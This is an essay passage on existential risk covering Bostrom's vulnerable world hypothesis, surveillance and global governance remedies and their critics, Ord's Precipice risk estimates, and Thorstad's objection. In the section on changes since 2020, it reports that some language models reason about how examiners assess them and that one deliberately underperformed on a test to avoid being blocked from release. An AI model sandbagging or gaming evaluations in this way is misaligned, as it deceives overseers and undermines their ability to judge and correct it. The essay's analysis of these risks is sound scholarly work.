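A firm that goes bankrupt loses only its own business, even if its failure damages hundreds of others, so it will spend less on resilience than would be best for everyone. Manheim compares this underinvestment to pollution, and in this respect his fragile world is close to Type-2b. But unlike emissions, which do damage as they build up, fragility may do none until a shock arrives. Moderate precautions can make things worse in the long run by preventing the small failures that would have revealed the weakness.

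The tsunami and the farm show that hidden dependence is real, but they are much weaker evidence for Manheim's full hypothesis that if technological development continues indefinitely, the chance of a shock large enough to cause complete collapse approaches certainty. That requires technology to keep favouring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical field, such as farming or transport, and Manheim grants that it might not. Computer networks are a counterexample, because their designers made them resilient on purpose. Much greater wealth could also make backups affordable, and better methods could make hidden weaknesses easier to find.

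If Manheim is right, restricting technology and improving global governance might still help with Bostrom's vulnerabilities, but more policing would not, because there is no apocalyptic residual to catch. Manheim would fund technologies that make systems more resilient, and would have researchers consider how a new technology might fail, and what else would fail with it, before the world depends on it.

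## Whether surveillance and global governance are the answer

If the world is vulnerable, at least one of the conditions that make it so has to change. Bostrom argues roughly as follows:

1. The hypothesis predicts devastation only if technological development continues and the semi-anarchic default condition persists. There are therefore four ways to *stabilize* the world, meaning to keep a vulnerability from ending in catastrophe: restrict technology, change people's motives, police preventively, or govern globally.
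2. Restricting technology and changing motives can each protect the world only partly.
3. More specific measures, such as secrecy, deterrence and control of materials, fail against at least some possible black balls.
4. A general ability to stabilize the world therefore requires both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.
5. That is a reason to develop both, and its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

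The four routes follow from how Bostrom words the hypothesis, so there is little in them to dispute. The conclusion depends heavily on the word "general". Someone could agree that nothing else protects against such a wide range of black balls and still settle for less demanding protection against the most likely ones.

### Restricting technology and changing motives

Bostrom thinks halting all technological development is unrealistic because, in his broad sense of "technology", it would mean ending almost all inventive activity everywhere. He also thinks the resulting stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Avoiding particular lines of research is more practical. His example is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. It could make weapons material easier to produce, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly compensate for that risk.

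Critics object to this position for opposite reasons. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how scholars study existential risk, Cremer and Kemp (2021) think the field dismisses bans too readily. A later version of the paper gives the example of weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to try to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty against such techniques seems to have curtailed further research. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok worries that bans restrain the wrong people. If governments prohibited laser enrichment, General Electric and Hitachi would obey, but North Korea and Iran might not. Both points could be right about different technologies. States probably gave up little by renouncing weather weapons, so the treaty is a weak precedent for banning technologies that could bring military dominance.

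Changing motives helps more when fewer people have the dangerous capability. If almost anyone can use it, somewhat reducing the number of people who would choose mass destruction (the "apocalyptic residual") barely helps. But a new biological method might need a specialist laboratory for its first few years, and screening the staff could delay misuse during that period. If only a few governments have the capability, changing their attitudes could help much more. Bostrom remarks that the option of a safe first strike would be far less alarming between states that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do.

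### Which remedy covers which danger

| | Restrict technology | Change motives | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type-1** (easy mass destruction) | Partial | Slight, except early on | Main remedy | Needed if some states won't police |
| **Type-2a** (powerful actors with destructive incentives) | Partial | Could help a lot | Unclear, possibly harmful | Main remedy |
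| **Type-2b** (many small harms) | Partial | Slight | Sometimes needed | Needed to make every state take part |
| **Type-0** (unforeseen accident) | Only if someone suspects the danger | Little | Little | Little |

Policing is the main remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities because punishment doesn't deter the apocalyptic residual, so the police have to stop each attack before it happens. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, they would have to be almost perfect. Suppose 100 people try to release it over the years, and the police have an independent 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance that they stop all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Raising the chance of stopping each person to 99.9 per cent increases this to about 90 per cent.

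Every country would need police this good, so Type-1 can require global governance too. Bostrom compares a state that refused, even if it did so because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Type-2b usually demands less of the police. In "worse global warming", a government could fine polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escaped punishment. Getting enough governments to adopt the rule would be harder.

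Domestic surveillance may do nothing about a race between states. If two governments are hurrying to deploy an unsafe AI system, each could watch every engineer in its own country and still have the same reason to hurry. Surveillance could even make matters worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' ability to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda. Better monitoring might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that the net effect would be harmful unless states also had a reliable way to settle disputes.

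An effective global authority could forbid all states from using the technology destructively. In the "safe first strike" scenario, it could order all nuclear weapons dismantled and send inspectors wherever necessary. Bostrom adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, this authority needn't be a fully legitimate institution. A single superpower would do if it were dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. His argument therefore supports an authority having a certain amount of power but doesn't establish who should hold it, which is the question many of his critics care about most.

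### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive preventive policing could look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time.

In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "freedom officer" in a "patriot monitoring station". The officer can question the wearer through the tag, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers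 for abuse. Bostrom deliberately chose Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways people could use such a system.

He calculates that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Whether that is right depends on how GDP is measured, which he doesn't specify. The world had about 7.7 billion people in 2019, so the total would have been about $1.08 trillion. At market exchange rates, world GDP was roughly $88 trillion, and the share would have been about 1.2 per cent. The claim holds only if GDP is measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. By that measure, world GDP was roughly $135 trillion, and the share would have been 0.8 per cent.

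Purchasing power parity makes sense for the wages of local officers, but less so for cameras and chips, which cost much the same everywhere. Still, the difference between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent wouldn't decide whether the world could afford the system. The $140 figure is more doubtful, because Bostrom assumes it as a future price and doesn't derive it from the cost of the parts and staff.

False alarms could be a bigger problem than money. Bostrom suggests that in the "easy nukes" scenario, after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, there would be 8,000 worldwide, and that ratio would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people. To keep to it, the authorities could wrongly select no more than one person in 10,000. At one in 1,000, they would imprison 8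 million innocent people. Continuous video should reduce this number, because an officer can check the footage before sending the police, but each check would take an officer's time.

### Building the system before the threat appears

Someone who accepts all this might still prefer to wait until a particular danger appears, but Bostrom gives two reasons to doubt that plan.

People don't always act on dangers they can see. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could break out at any time, and getting rid of most of the weapons would have greatly reduced the risk. Decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, while the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms.

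There may also be too little time. A surveillance system on this scale would take many years to build, and treaties can take decades. But a blogger looking for page views could explain in a single post how anyone could turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. Governments might then have only days or hours to respond. They might also face Szilard's problem of being unable to explain the danger without spreading the dangerous information.

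Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He concedes that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to activate it. He quotes a warning that even if officials used cameras in every home scrupulously for years, the cameras would be hard to remove and very useful to a later government that wanted to abuse them.

The timing argument is stronger for institutions than for surveillance. States that already have a working way to negotiate and inspect can apply it to a new weapon. A surveillance system is harder to prepare for an unknown threat, because its operators must know what a dangerous act looks like and may learn that only when the threat arrives. The history is also less one-sided than the nuclear example suggests. Bostrom mentions in a note that governments successfully dealt with damage to the ozone layer through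 the Montreal Protocol.

### The risk of permanent totalitarianism

A totalitarian world government that never fell would be an existential catastrophe even though humanity would survive. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) treats this as a global danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He opens by saying that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century.

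Those regimes at least didn't last. In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao. He considers new leaders and freer rivals abroad important reasons why totalitarian rule softens or ends. A world government would have no rivals abroad. In a 2008 post on the same site, he estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He warns that turning to world government to prevent catastrophes could easily lead to a worse one.

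Caplan admits that the 5 per cent involves guesswork. He is also estimating the risk in the world as he expects it to develop, so the figure doesn't measure how much a Panopticon would add to the danger. The mechanism by which a Panopticon could add to it is more convincing than the number. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, a totalitarian regime seeking permanence would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and political change. No regime has come close, but one that captured an existing world government with universal surveillance would start with most of this already done. Its subjects would also have nowhere to go, as the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in an essay for the Cato Institute, an American think tank.

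Bostrom raises much of this himself. He describes a world government as a single point of failure, because a harmful ideology or interest group that captured it might never allow experiments with anything better. He has three replies:

- Designers could divide control of the system, so that it worked only with permission from several independent parties and gave each official only the information needed for a particular decision.
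- A careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it took the place of a worse one begun in a panic.
- Even if the risk of totalitarianism rose, protection against Type-1 threats might be worth it.

The last reply is weaker than it looks, because the ordinary hypothesis concerns devastation that humanity could recover from. Suppose, for illustration, that a Panopticon would remove a 10 per cent risk of devastation but add a 1 per cent risk of permanent totalitarianism. It would do more expected harm than good if permanent totalitarianism were more than ten times as bad as the devastation. The Panopticon looks much better under the stricter x-VWH, where both losses would be permanent.

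Tabarrok also argues that states caused the human-made events closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. A government charged with protecting humanity forever would first have to stay in power, so he expects it to crush dissent, suppress inventions that might create rivals, and develop dangerous weapons for its own use. He also rejects the idea that states need only more power to solve coordination problems. They can already tax pollution within their borders, but many subsidize fossil fuels instead.

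That is a good reason not to assume that a powerful government would be protective. The death tolls are less decisive, because many of those deaths came from wars of conquest, which an effective world government might prevent, and most governments do not kill a large share of their own citizens. But technology could weaken one restraint on governments. Bostrom imagines in a note that a centralized AI police force could suppress any revolt while robots replaced workers, so a ruler could kill much of the population without losing power or wrecking the economy. He thinks such a ruler would often have less reason to do so, being secure and rich.

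Repression might also create more of the people the system exists to stop. Ćirković calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. A novel isn't evidence of how often this happens, but the effect wouldn't need to be large to matter. In the policing example above, if repression doubled the number of attackers from 100 to 200, the chance of stopping them all would fall from 90 to 82 per cent.

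### Emergency powers and small probabilities

Even a government that never became totalitarian might use the fear of extinction to escape ordinary limits on its power. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to threats by taking emergency powers and then keep them. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions broadly underpin the country's present surveillance network. The nuclear threat led the country to give the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths under governments with more emergency provisions, after controlling for the disasters' size and severity.

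The Patriot Act supports the fear that emergency measures will outlast the emergency, but it also supports Bostrom's worry that frightened governments will build surveillance hastily. Cremer and Kemp object more directly to his remedy, arguing that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. Bostrom could rightly answer that no country has tried anything like the Panopticon, but that also means nobody has evidence that it would work. Cremer and Kemp also object that armed forces, large technology companies and powerful states create many of the worst hazards and also control the surveillance.

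A related worry from decision theory is *fanaticism*, in which an outcome with enormous value can dominate a decision however improbable it is. This can happen when actions are judged by their *expected value*, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Cremer and Kemp quote an earlier argument in which Bostrom allows a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵⁴ people could exist in the future, which gives an expected 10⁵² people. A policy that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then be worth 10³² lives, and hardly any loss of liberty could outweigh it.

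*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* doesn't rely on this reasoning, because Bostrom makes the strength of the reason for his remedies depend on how probable the hypothesis is. If surveillance had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing 1.2 billion deaths, his threshold for devastation, it would save 1,200 lives in expectation, a small benefit for a trillion dollars a year and the loss of everyone's privacy. The objection applies to anyone who combines his remedies with the value of an astronomically large future. Cremer and Kemp would disregard speculative risks below a set threshold and have deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens judge proposed policies.

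In *Existential security*, Hobson, a researcher on existential risk, and Corry, a scholar of international politics, explain why such powers might have no natural end (Hobson and Corry, 2023). A threat, such as an army at the border, is usually direct and can pass, but a risk is only a possibility of future harm, and there will always be more risks. They fear that treating every risk as a security matter would make exceptional measures permanent. They also ask who would speak for "humanity", since a powerful group could present its own interests as everyone's.

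### What Bostrom recommends

Cremer and Kemp call surveillance and extreme policing Bostrom's "preferred solution", but he writes, "This paper offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments." He says almost nothing about the disadvantages because they are already well known, and he warns readers not to infer from his silence that they are weak. He claims to offer a *pro tanto* reason, one that counts in favour of something but that other reasons can outweigh.

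Readers of Tabarrok's essay had the same dispute with him. One commenter objected that Bostrom analyses a surveillance state without advocating one. Tabarrok conceded that his wording was sloppy. But he pointed to the summary of policy implications at the start of Bostrom's paper, which states that a general defence against easily made weapons of mass destruction would need ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance. He thought vaccines or protective equipment might work instead. The commenter replied that if they did, the weapon wouldn't devastate civilization by default and so wouldn't be a black ball.

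The commenter is right about the definition, but a government has to decide before it knows which kind of weapon it faces. It can't assume that vaccines will fail, and whether such protection could arrive in time is a separate question. Bostrom's clear disclaimer answers the charge that he endorses the Panopticon, but an official may still read only the summary. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, does weigh the costs and benefits and concludes that worldwide real-time surveillance isn't currently a good idea.

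### Protecting one technology at a time

Bostrom and Tabarrok agree more about smaller steps. Bostrom suggests it might be prudent to start with the fields where black balls seem most likely, and Tabarrok accepts that moderate international governance could bring some easy reductions in risk.

Biotechnology is the main example. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that assemble it to a requested sequence. Before making it, a company can check who the customer is and compare the order with the genomes of known pathogens. Bostrom suggests limiting DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers, so that not just anyone could buy a synthesis machine. He also suggests background checks for staff in certain laboratories, tracking of important materials and equipment, and better systems for whistleblowers. These measures would affect a limited set of firms and scientists and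 would not require anyone to wear a camera at home.

Existing controls on dangerous pathogens show where such measures can fail. American institutions that handle these organisms must vet employees who will have access to them, and such controls have become more important since the 2001 anthrax attacks. Bostrom points out that rules differ between countries, so someone with bad intentions can look for a country with lax ones. He also notes that the controls focus on physical samples, although information and techniques are increasingly the greater concern. Someone who knows a pathogen's sequence and owns a synthesis machine may not need a sample or a supplier.

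Screening could also miss a harmful sequence that doesn't resemble any known pathogen, and it doesn't protect against a black ball from another field. It wouldn't restrain a government that wanted a biological weapon either, because that government could make the DNA in its own laboratories.

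## The precipice: a limited period of high existential risk

Bostrom gives no probability for his hypothesis and no date by which a black ball might appear. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates both probability and timing, though for a narrower set of disasters. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that humanity now has the power to destroy itself, while its wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". He calls this period the Precipice, dates its start to the first atomic test in July 1945, and expects it to last a few centuries at most. By then, he thinks, humanity will either have made itself safe or, in all likelihood, have lost its future for good.

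Ord illustrates the gap between power and wisdom with an incident from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, an American warship dropped small depth charges as warning shots near the Soviet submarine B-59. The submarine was out of radio contact, the temperature on board was 45 to 60°C, and crew members were fainting from carbon dioxide. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, which would have been enough to authorize a launch on any of the other three submarines in the group. But B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused and persuaded Savitsky to surface.

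Ord thinks a launch would most likely have led to full-scale nuclear war. Even that might not have been an existential catastrophe, since he does not count "new dark ages" from which humanity could recover. The incident is good evidence that a war could have started by accident, but it is little help in judging whether the damage would have been permanent.

### Ord's estimates

Ord discusses his estimates in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Each estimate is his best guess at the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

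| Source of risk | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with ours) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total, including everything else** | **1 in 6** |

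"Everything else" accounts for between 1 in 30 and 1 in 20. Ord rounded most of the figures to the nearest factor of ten, and he doesn't expect readers to find them compelling. He gave numbers because a "serious" risk could mean one in a million or one in ten.

The figures rest on very different kinds of evidence. The evidence on natural risks includes a long track record, since *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural risk had been 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 500 million. The real risk must therefore be much lower, and Ord concludes that it is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century. His best guess for total natural risk is about 1 in 10,000 per century.

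Human-made risks have no such record. Ord gets his figure for AI by multiplying two judgements, a 50 per cent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20 per cent chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. For pandemics, he argues that natural selection favours pathogens that spread, not ones that kill everyone, whereas a weapons programme or a murderous cult might aim to kill everyone. This is a good reason to think engineered pandemics are more dangerous than natural ones, but it doesn't show that they are over 300 times more dangerous, as his figures imply.

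Ord knows of no mechanism by which climate change would plausibly cause extinction. Most of his 1 in 1,000 risk estimate accounts for the possibility that scientists have missed such a mechanism. Nuclear weapons, for example, had existed for almost four decades before researchers described nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause.

In his total of 1 in 6, Ord already assumes that people will respond to the danger. If humanity kept mostly ignoring it, he would put the risk at about 1 in 3. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and he expects people to remove one of them in time.

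### Why the period must be short

If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 per cent, and its chance of surviving twenty would be under 3 per cent. It would have an even chance of lasting a little less than four centuries. This is why Ord thinks of the Precipice as an era, like the Renaissance, rather than the permanent condition of a technological species.

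How long the dangerous period could last depends heavily on the estimated risk. At 1 per cent per century, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries, and the period could go on for thousands of years, as Ord accepts. A risk of 1 in 6 per century can't continue for long, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether it would end because people reduced the risk or because they died from it.

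Safety would have to last, because even a small risk each century eventually adds up, as it does over repeated draws from Bostrom's urn. Ord's goal is *existential security*, a state in which existential risk is low and institutions keep it low.

### Risk factors and competition

Competition doesn't appear in Ord's table, because a race doesn't destroy humanity by itself. He treats it as a *risk factor*, something that raises the total risk by making other catastrophes more likely. He measures a risk factor by how much the total would fall without it. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he guesses that a guarantee against great-power war this century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A tenth of 1 in 6 is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. That is more than 150 times his figure for all natural risks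 combined, so by his estimates, easing tension between China and the United States may do more for humanity's survival than looking for asteroids.

Risk factors can overlap, so their contributions may add up to more than the total risk. Suppose that 2 percentage points of risk arise only when two governments are hostile and their AI developers are racing. Ending either the hostility or the race removes the 2 points, and ending both removes no more. Ord also warns that the concept of risk factors is easy to abuse. Almost anything worthwhile, such as better education, probably lowers existential risk a little, and people could use this to justify whatever they already wanted to work on.

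Commercial rivalry could be a risk factor in the same sense. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from 2024, Ord describes how competition between specialist AI laboratories turned into a race between the world's largest companies. He worries that this will push the laboratories into riskier deployments and make it harder for them to stop if their systems become too dangerous. He doesn't estimate how much risk this adds. If racing were responsible for a quarter of the existential risk he attributes to AI, for example, ending it would remove 2.5 percentage points, more than ending the threat of great-power war would. The actual share depends on how much safety developers give up when they compete.

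### What has changed since 2020

By 2024, Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, with no clear change in either direction for pandemics or AI. He did not publish new odds, because the old ones were heavily rounded and none of the risks had changed much.

- **Climate change.** Emissions were well below the worst path that scientists had considered. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. Lower emissions reduced the danger, whereas the narrower range showed that it had been smaller than feared all along.
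- **Nuclear war.** Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major American–Russian arms treaty was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn.
- **Pandemics.** Researchers developed several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and language models were starting to make dangerous biological knowledge easier to use.
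- **AI.** Governments had begun to take extinction risk seriously, but racing had become worse. The leading systems had changed from game-playing agents, which pursue a goal against opposition, to language models, which had absorbed a great deal about human values and were not inherently agents.

That last piece of good news has partly reversed. In another podcast interview, *Toby Ord – Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he explains that developers now train language models by rewarding success at tasks such as programming, which has made them more like agents again. Some reason about how their examiners will assess them, and one deliberately did badly on a test after learning that a high score would prevent its release. His book called the case for AI risk the most speculative of any major risk it covered. He now considers it "certainly less speculative", though he adds that some bright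 people in the field still think it is overblown.

Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports a further concern that if AI speeds up AI research, a laboratory with a one-year lead could suddenly be many effective years ahead, which would give everyone a stronger reason to race. AI might also speed up work on capabilities more than on safety, so that developers reach each level of capability less prepared. Ord now favours a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human abilities), lasting until society finds a compelling case for lifting it.

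### How this differs from the vulnerable world hypothesis

Ord and Bostrom worry about many of the same technologies, and people often cite them together, but they make different claims.

| | Vulnerable world hypothesis | The precipice |
|---|---|---|
| **Size of the harm** | At least 15% of people dead, or world GDP halved for over a decade | Permanent loss of humanity's potential |
| **Probability** | No figure; devastation is extremely likely *if* the hypothesis is true and its conditions persist | About 1 in 6 in the next hundred years |
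| **Does the danger end?** | Not necessarily | Yes, in safety or catastrophe, within a few centuries |
| **Remedy** | Much stronger preventive policing and global governance | Reduce the largest risks now, then build lasting norms, treaties and institutions |

Either claim could be true without the other. If a cheap weapon killed a billion or two people every few centuries and civilization recovered each time, the world would be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, but the existential catastrophe Ord warns of might never happen. Conversely, a dangerous transition to advanced AI could put humanity on a precipice now even if no later invention made devastation extremely likely.

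The two views are most alike in what they predict if nothing changes. Someone who thinks the risk will stay at 1 in 6 per century unless the world's institutions improve a great deal must also think that, without that improvement, the chance of existential catastrophe within twenty centuries is 97 per cent. This is very close to Bostrom's stricter hypothesis, the x-VWH.

Ord's and Bostrom's remedies differ more in emphasis than in kind, since Ord also wants global governance. But Ord starts from particular dangers and doesn't need the defence against every possible black ball that leads Bostrom to universal surveillance. Ord also counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so a surveillance state that might become one adds to the existential risk he is trying to reduce.

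### Thorstad's objection

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that, contrary to intuition, a higher risk of extinction often does not make preventing extinction more important. He grants that the risk is about 20 per cent per century and that future lives matter, then asks whether reducing the risk has "astronomical" value, far beyond that of fighting poverty or disease, as many philosophers believe.

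His simplest model, which he credits to Ord, assumes that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and that nothing has value after extinction. The first century then contributes *v*(1 − *r*) in expectation, the second *v*(1 − *r*)², and so on. The whole future is worth

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If each century has value *v* and existential risk stays at 20 per cent per century, the expected value of the future is only 4*v*. If the risk stays at 0.1 per cent, the expected value is 999*v*.

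Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Halving the risk of extinction is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk starts at 20 per cent or 2 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, people remove ten times as much risk, but the future they save is worth only a tenth as much because humanity will probably die out soon anyway. A reduction of one percentage point is therefore worth less when the starting risk is higher. If *v* is the value of a century of human existence, going from 20 to 19 per cent is worth 0.05*v*, while going from 2 to 1 per cent is worth 0.5*v*.

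Thorstad also considers the case where later centuries are more valuable, perhaps because the population grows. If the present century is worth *v* and the *n*th century is worth *n*²*v*, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5*v* when the risk is 20 per cent and 49,950*v* when it is 0.2 per cent. Someone who thinks the risk is low again has far more reason to reduce it than someone who thinks it is high.

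The conclusion changes if the risk later falls. Suppose that humanity faces *N* centuries at risk *r*, counting this one, and a much lower risk *s* in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by *f* is then worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

The first term is the benefit during the dangerous period and can't exceed *v*. The second is the added chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. With *r* at 20 per cent, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth the following:

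| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| **0.1%** | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| **0.01%** | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and should do almost anything to survive it. The other must get through a whole year, which is practically impossible, and might as well enjoy the time left. High risk makes reducing it astronomically urgent only if humanity resembles the first person, so Ord's argument requires both a short dangerous period and very low risk afterwards. Thorstad calls this assumption the *time of perils hypothesis*, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

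### Will the risk fall?

Thorstad sees a tension in believing that the period of high risk will end. If new technology has made the present dangerous, more powerful technology ought to make the future even more dangerous. He considers three reasons for expecting risk to fall instead.

The first is growing wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will become more prudent, patient and united, but Thorstad finds little detail on how this would reduce risk so much, so quickly. He points out that China and India each already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's population. Even for a country with only 5 per cent, joining a united world would mean that decisions took just twenty times as many people into account, which is well short of what the argument needs. Ord had also expected a clear and present danger to unite people, but he acknowledges that unity during the pandemic lasted only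 a few months before the response became polarized. He has since put more weight on moral change. According to Wiblin, Ord points out that most scientists don't want to clone humans, although they could. That norm is impressive, but it is probably easier to keep than one against building superintelligence, which promises far more money and power.

Growing wealth might also lower the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend more on safety and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad regards this as one of the best arguments. His main objection is that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the largest risks Ord identifies come from technology itself. The result also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety. However, every country benefits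 from a safer world whether or not it pays, so each would prefer that others pay.

The last hope is space settlement. If five settlements each had a 20 per cent chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing all five would be only 0.03 per cent, provided the risks were truly independent. Settlements would protect well against asteroids, which hardly contribute to Ord's total, but much less well against a hostile superintelligence or a pathogen that someone could carry to Mars. Matthew Rendall criticises Thorstad on this point in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), but he shares the underlying worry and suspects that humanity won't survive in the long run without "a real game-changer".

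AI might end the dangerous period, but Thorstad leaves it out of his argument. An earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022), limits the claim to arguments that don't appeal to AI. In a note to the 2023 paper, he mentions that AI could end the period by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every risk, but he considers the question too large to settle there. This is a big omission, because AI makes up more than half of Ord's total risk estimate. Ord also treats AI as a transition that humanity either survives or doesn't, so this part of the risk might not recur every century.

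That alone wouldn't be enough to support the argument for astronomical value. If the AI risk disappeared after this century and Ord's other risks stayed the same, the total risk would still be about 7 per cent per century, and by Thorstad's formula the future would be worth only 12.5*v*. AI would have to help reduce the other risks as well. A single entity powerful enough to do that would raise the same fears of permanent tyranny as Bostrom's world government.

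A defender of Ord could reply that nobody needs to be certain the risk will fall. Someone who gives a 10 per cent probability to the best case in the table, and ignores the others, still gets an expected gain of 16*v*. This reply is fair at 10 per cent but less attractive at one in a million, where the argument starts to depend on tiny probabilities of enormous value. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also objects to calculations that treat a reduction in this century's risk as if it lowered the risk over humanity's whole future.

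### Present lives and disputed numbers

The case for urgency need not rely on the distant future. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Tim Gowers (2026) calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Thorstad's result is compatible with this. In his model, *v* is the value of an entire century of human existence, so a gain of 0.1*v* is small only compared with the astronomical figures he criticizes. He accepts that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be cost-effective enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today.

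This argument depends on the absolute size of the risk, and many people reject Ord's numbers. AI and engineered pandemics together make up about four-fifths of his total. If both figures were ten times too high and the rest were right, the total would be about 1 in 20. Humanity would then have a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries at the same level of risk, and the claim that the period must be short would be much weaker. If his estimates for the remaining human-made risks were also ten times too high, the total would be below 1 in 50, which is still frightening but would hardly justify the term "precipice".

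Experience won't quickly settle how high the risk is. Someone who thinks it equally likely that the risk is 1 in 6 per century and that it is practically zero should still give the higher figure a probability of about 45 per cent after a century without a catastrophe, because even at that level of risk there is a 5 in 6 chance of avoiding one. The years since 1945 are therefore weak evidence against Ord's estimate, and even weaker evidence about AI and engineered pathogens, which have been powerful for only a small part of that time.

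## A basic model of developers who trade safety for speed

Ord thinks racing makes an AI catastrophe more likely, but he doesn't estimate how much safety competitors would give up to get ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman calculated this for an idealized race to build the first powerful AI. The mathematics isn't specific to AI, and they suggest applying it to other technologies where arriving first brings a large advantage.

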